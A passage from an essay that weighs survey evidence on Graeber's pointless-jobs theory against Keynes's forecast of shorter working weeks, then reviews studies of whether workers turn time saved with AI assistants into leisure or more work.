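His best-known evidence was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. That is a demanding standard. Someone who sells garden furniture might fairly say that her job does not meet it, even though her work is useful to her customers.

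Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell tested Graeber's theory using the European Working Conditions Survey, which asks workers how often they feel they are doing useful work. In a paper published online in 2021, they found that only 4.8 per cent rarely or never felt this in 2015, down from 7.8 per cent in 2005, whereas Graeber had expected the problem to grow. Cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work he considered essential, were more likely to feel their work was useless than many office workers. Workers who felt this way were also more likely to report bad management and a lack of respect, so Soffia and colleagues concluded that the feeling often reflects how employers treat people rather than what the job produces.

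Simon Walo's 2023 study of 1,811 American workers gave Graeber's argument more support. About 19 per cent rarely or never felt that their work was useful or did any good for society. After Walo accounted for working conditions, people in finance and sales were still more than twice as likely as others to say this, and managers were nearly twice as likely. These are among the occupations Graeber singled out.

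Neither survey can show whether a job is useless. A lobbyist may believe in work that only cancels out a rival lobbyist's, and a clerk may not see what happens to the records she keeps. The rival lobbyists' jobs can also be profitable for their employers and still add nothing for society, without any of the status-seeking in Graeber's theory.

Even if the workers are right, pointless jobs cannot explain most of the gap between actual working hours and Keynes's forecast. If those jobs vanished and everyone shared the remaining work equally, a 40-hour week would shrink to 38 hours on the European figure, about 32 on the American one and 25 on the YouGov one.

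### What happens to time saved with AI

Much of the time people save with AI goes into more work. The Danish chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey saved only about an hour a week. More than 80 per cent of them spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created new duties for about 8 per cent of workers, including some who did not use them, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework.

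An employee whose contract fixes her hours has little reason to use the time automation saves her to work a shorter day. If she is paid by the hour, leaving early costs her money. If she is on a salary, her manager may give her other work. A freelancer who charges by the project can keep the time, at least until competitors with the same tools lower their prices.

Unpaid overtime is easier to cut, because the employee loses no pay by stopping. In a 2025 study, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks they did. Workers therefore seem to have kept some of the saved time as free time,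 though the experiment lasted only six months and employers may have raised their expectations since.

In American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, Wei Jiang and colleagues found instead that people in occupations more exposed to AI began to work longer hours and have less leisure than others. They suggest that when AI makes an hour of work more productive, employers and workers both want more hours, which is the substitution effect again. They compared occupations rather than people with and without AI, so other changes, such as the spread of remote work, could account for some of the difference.
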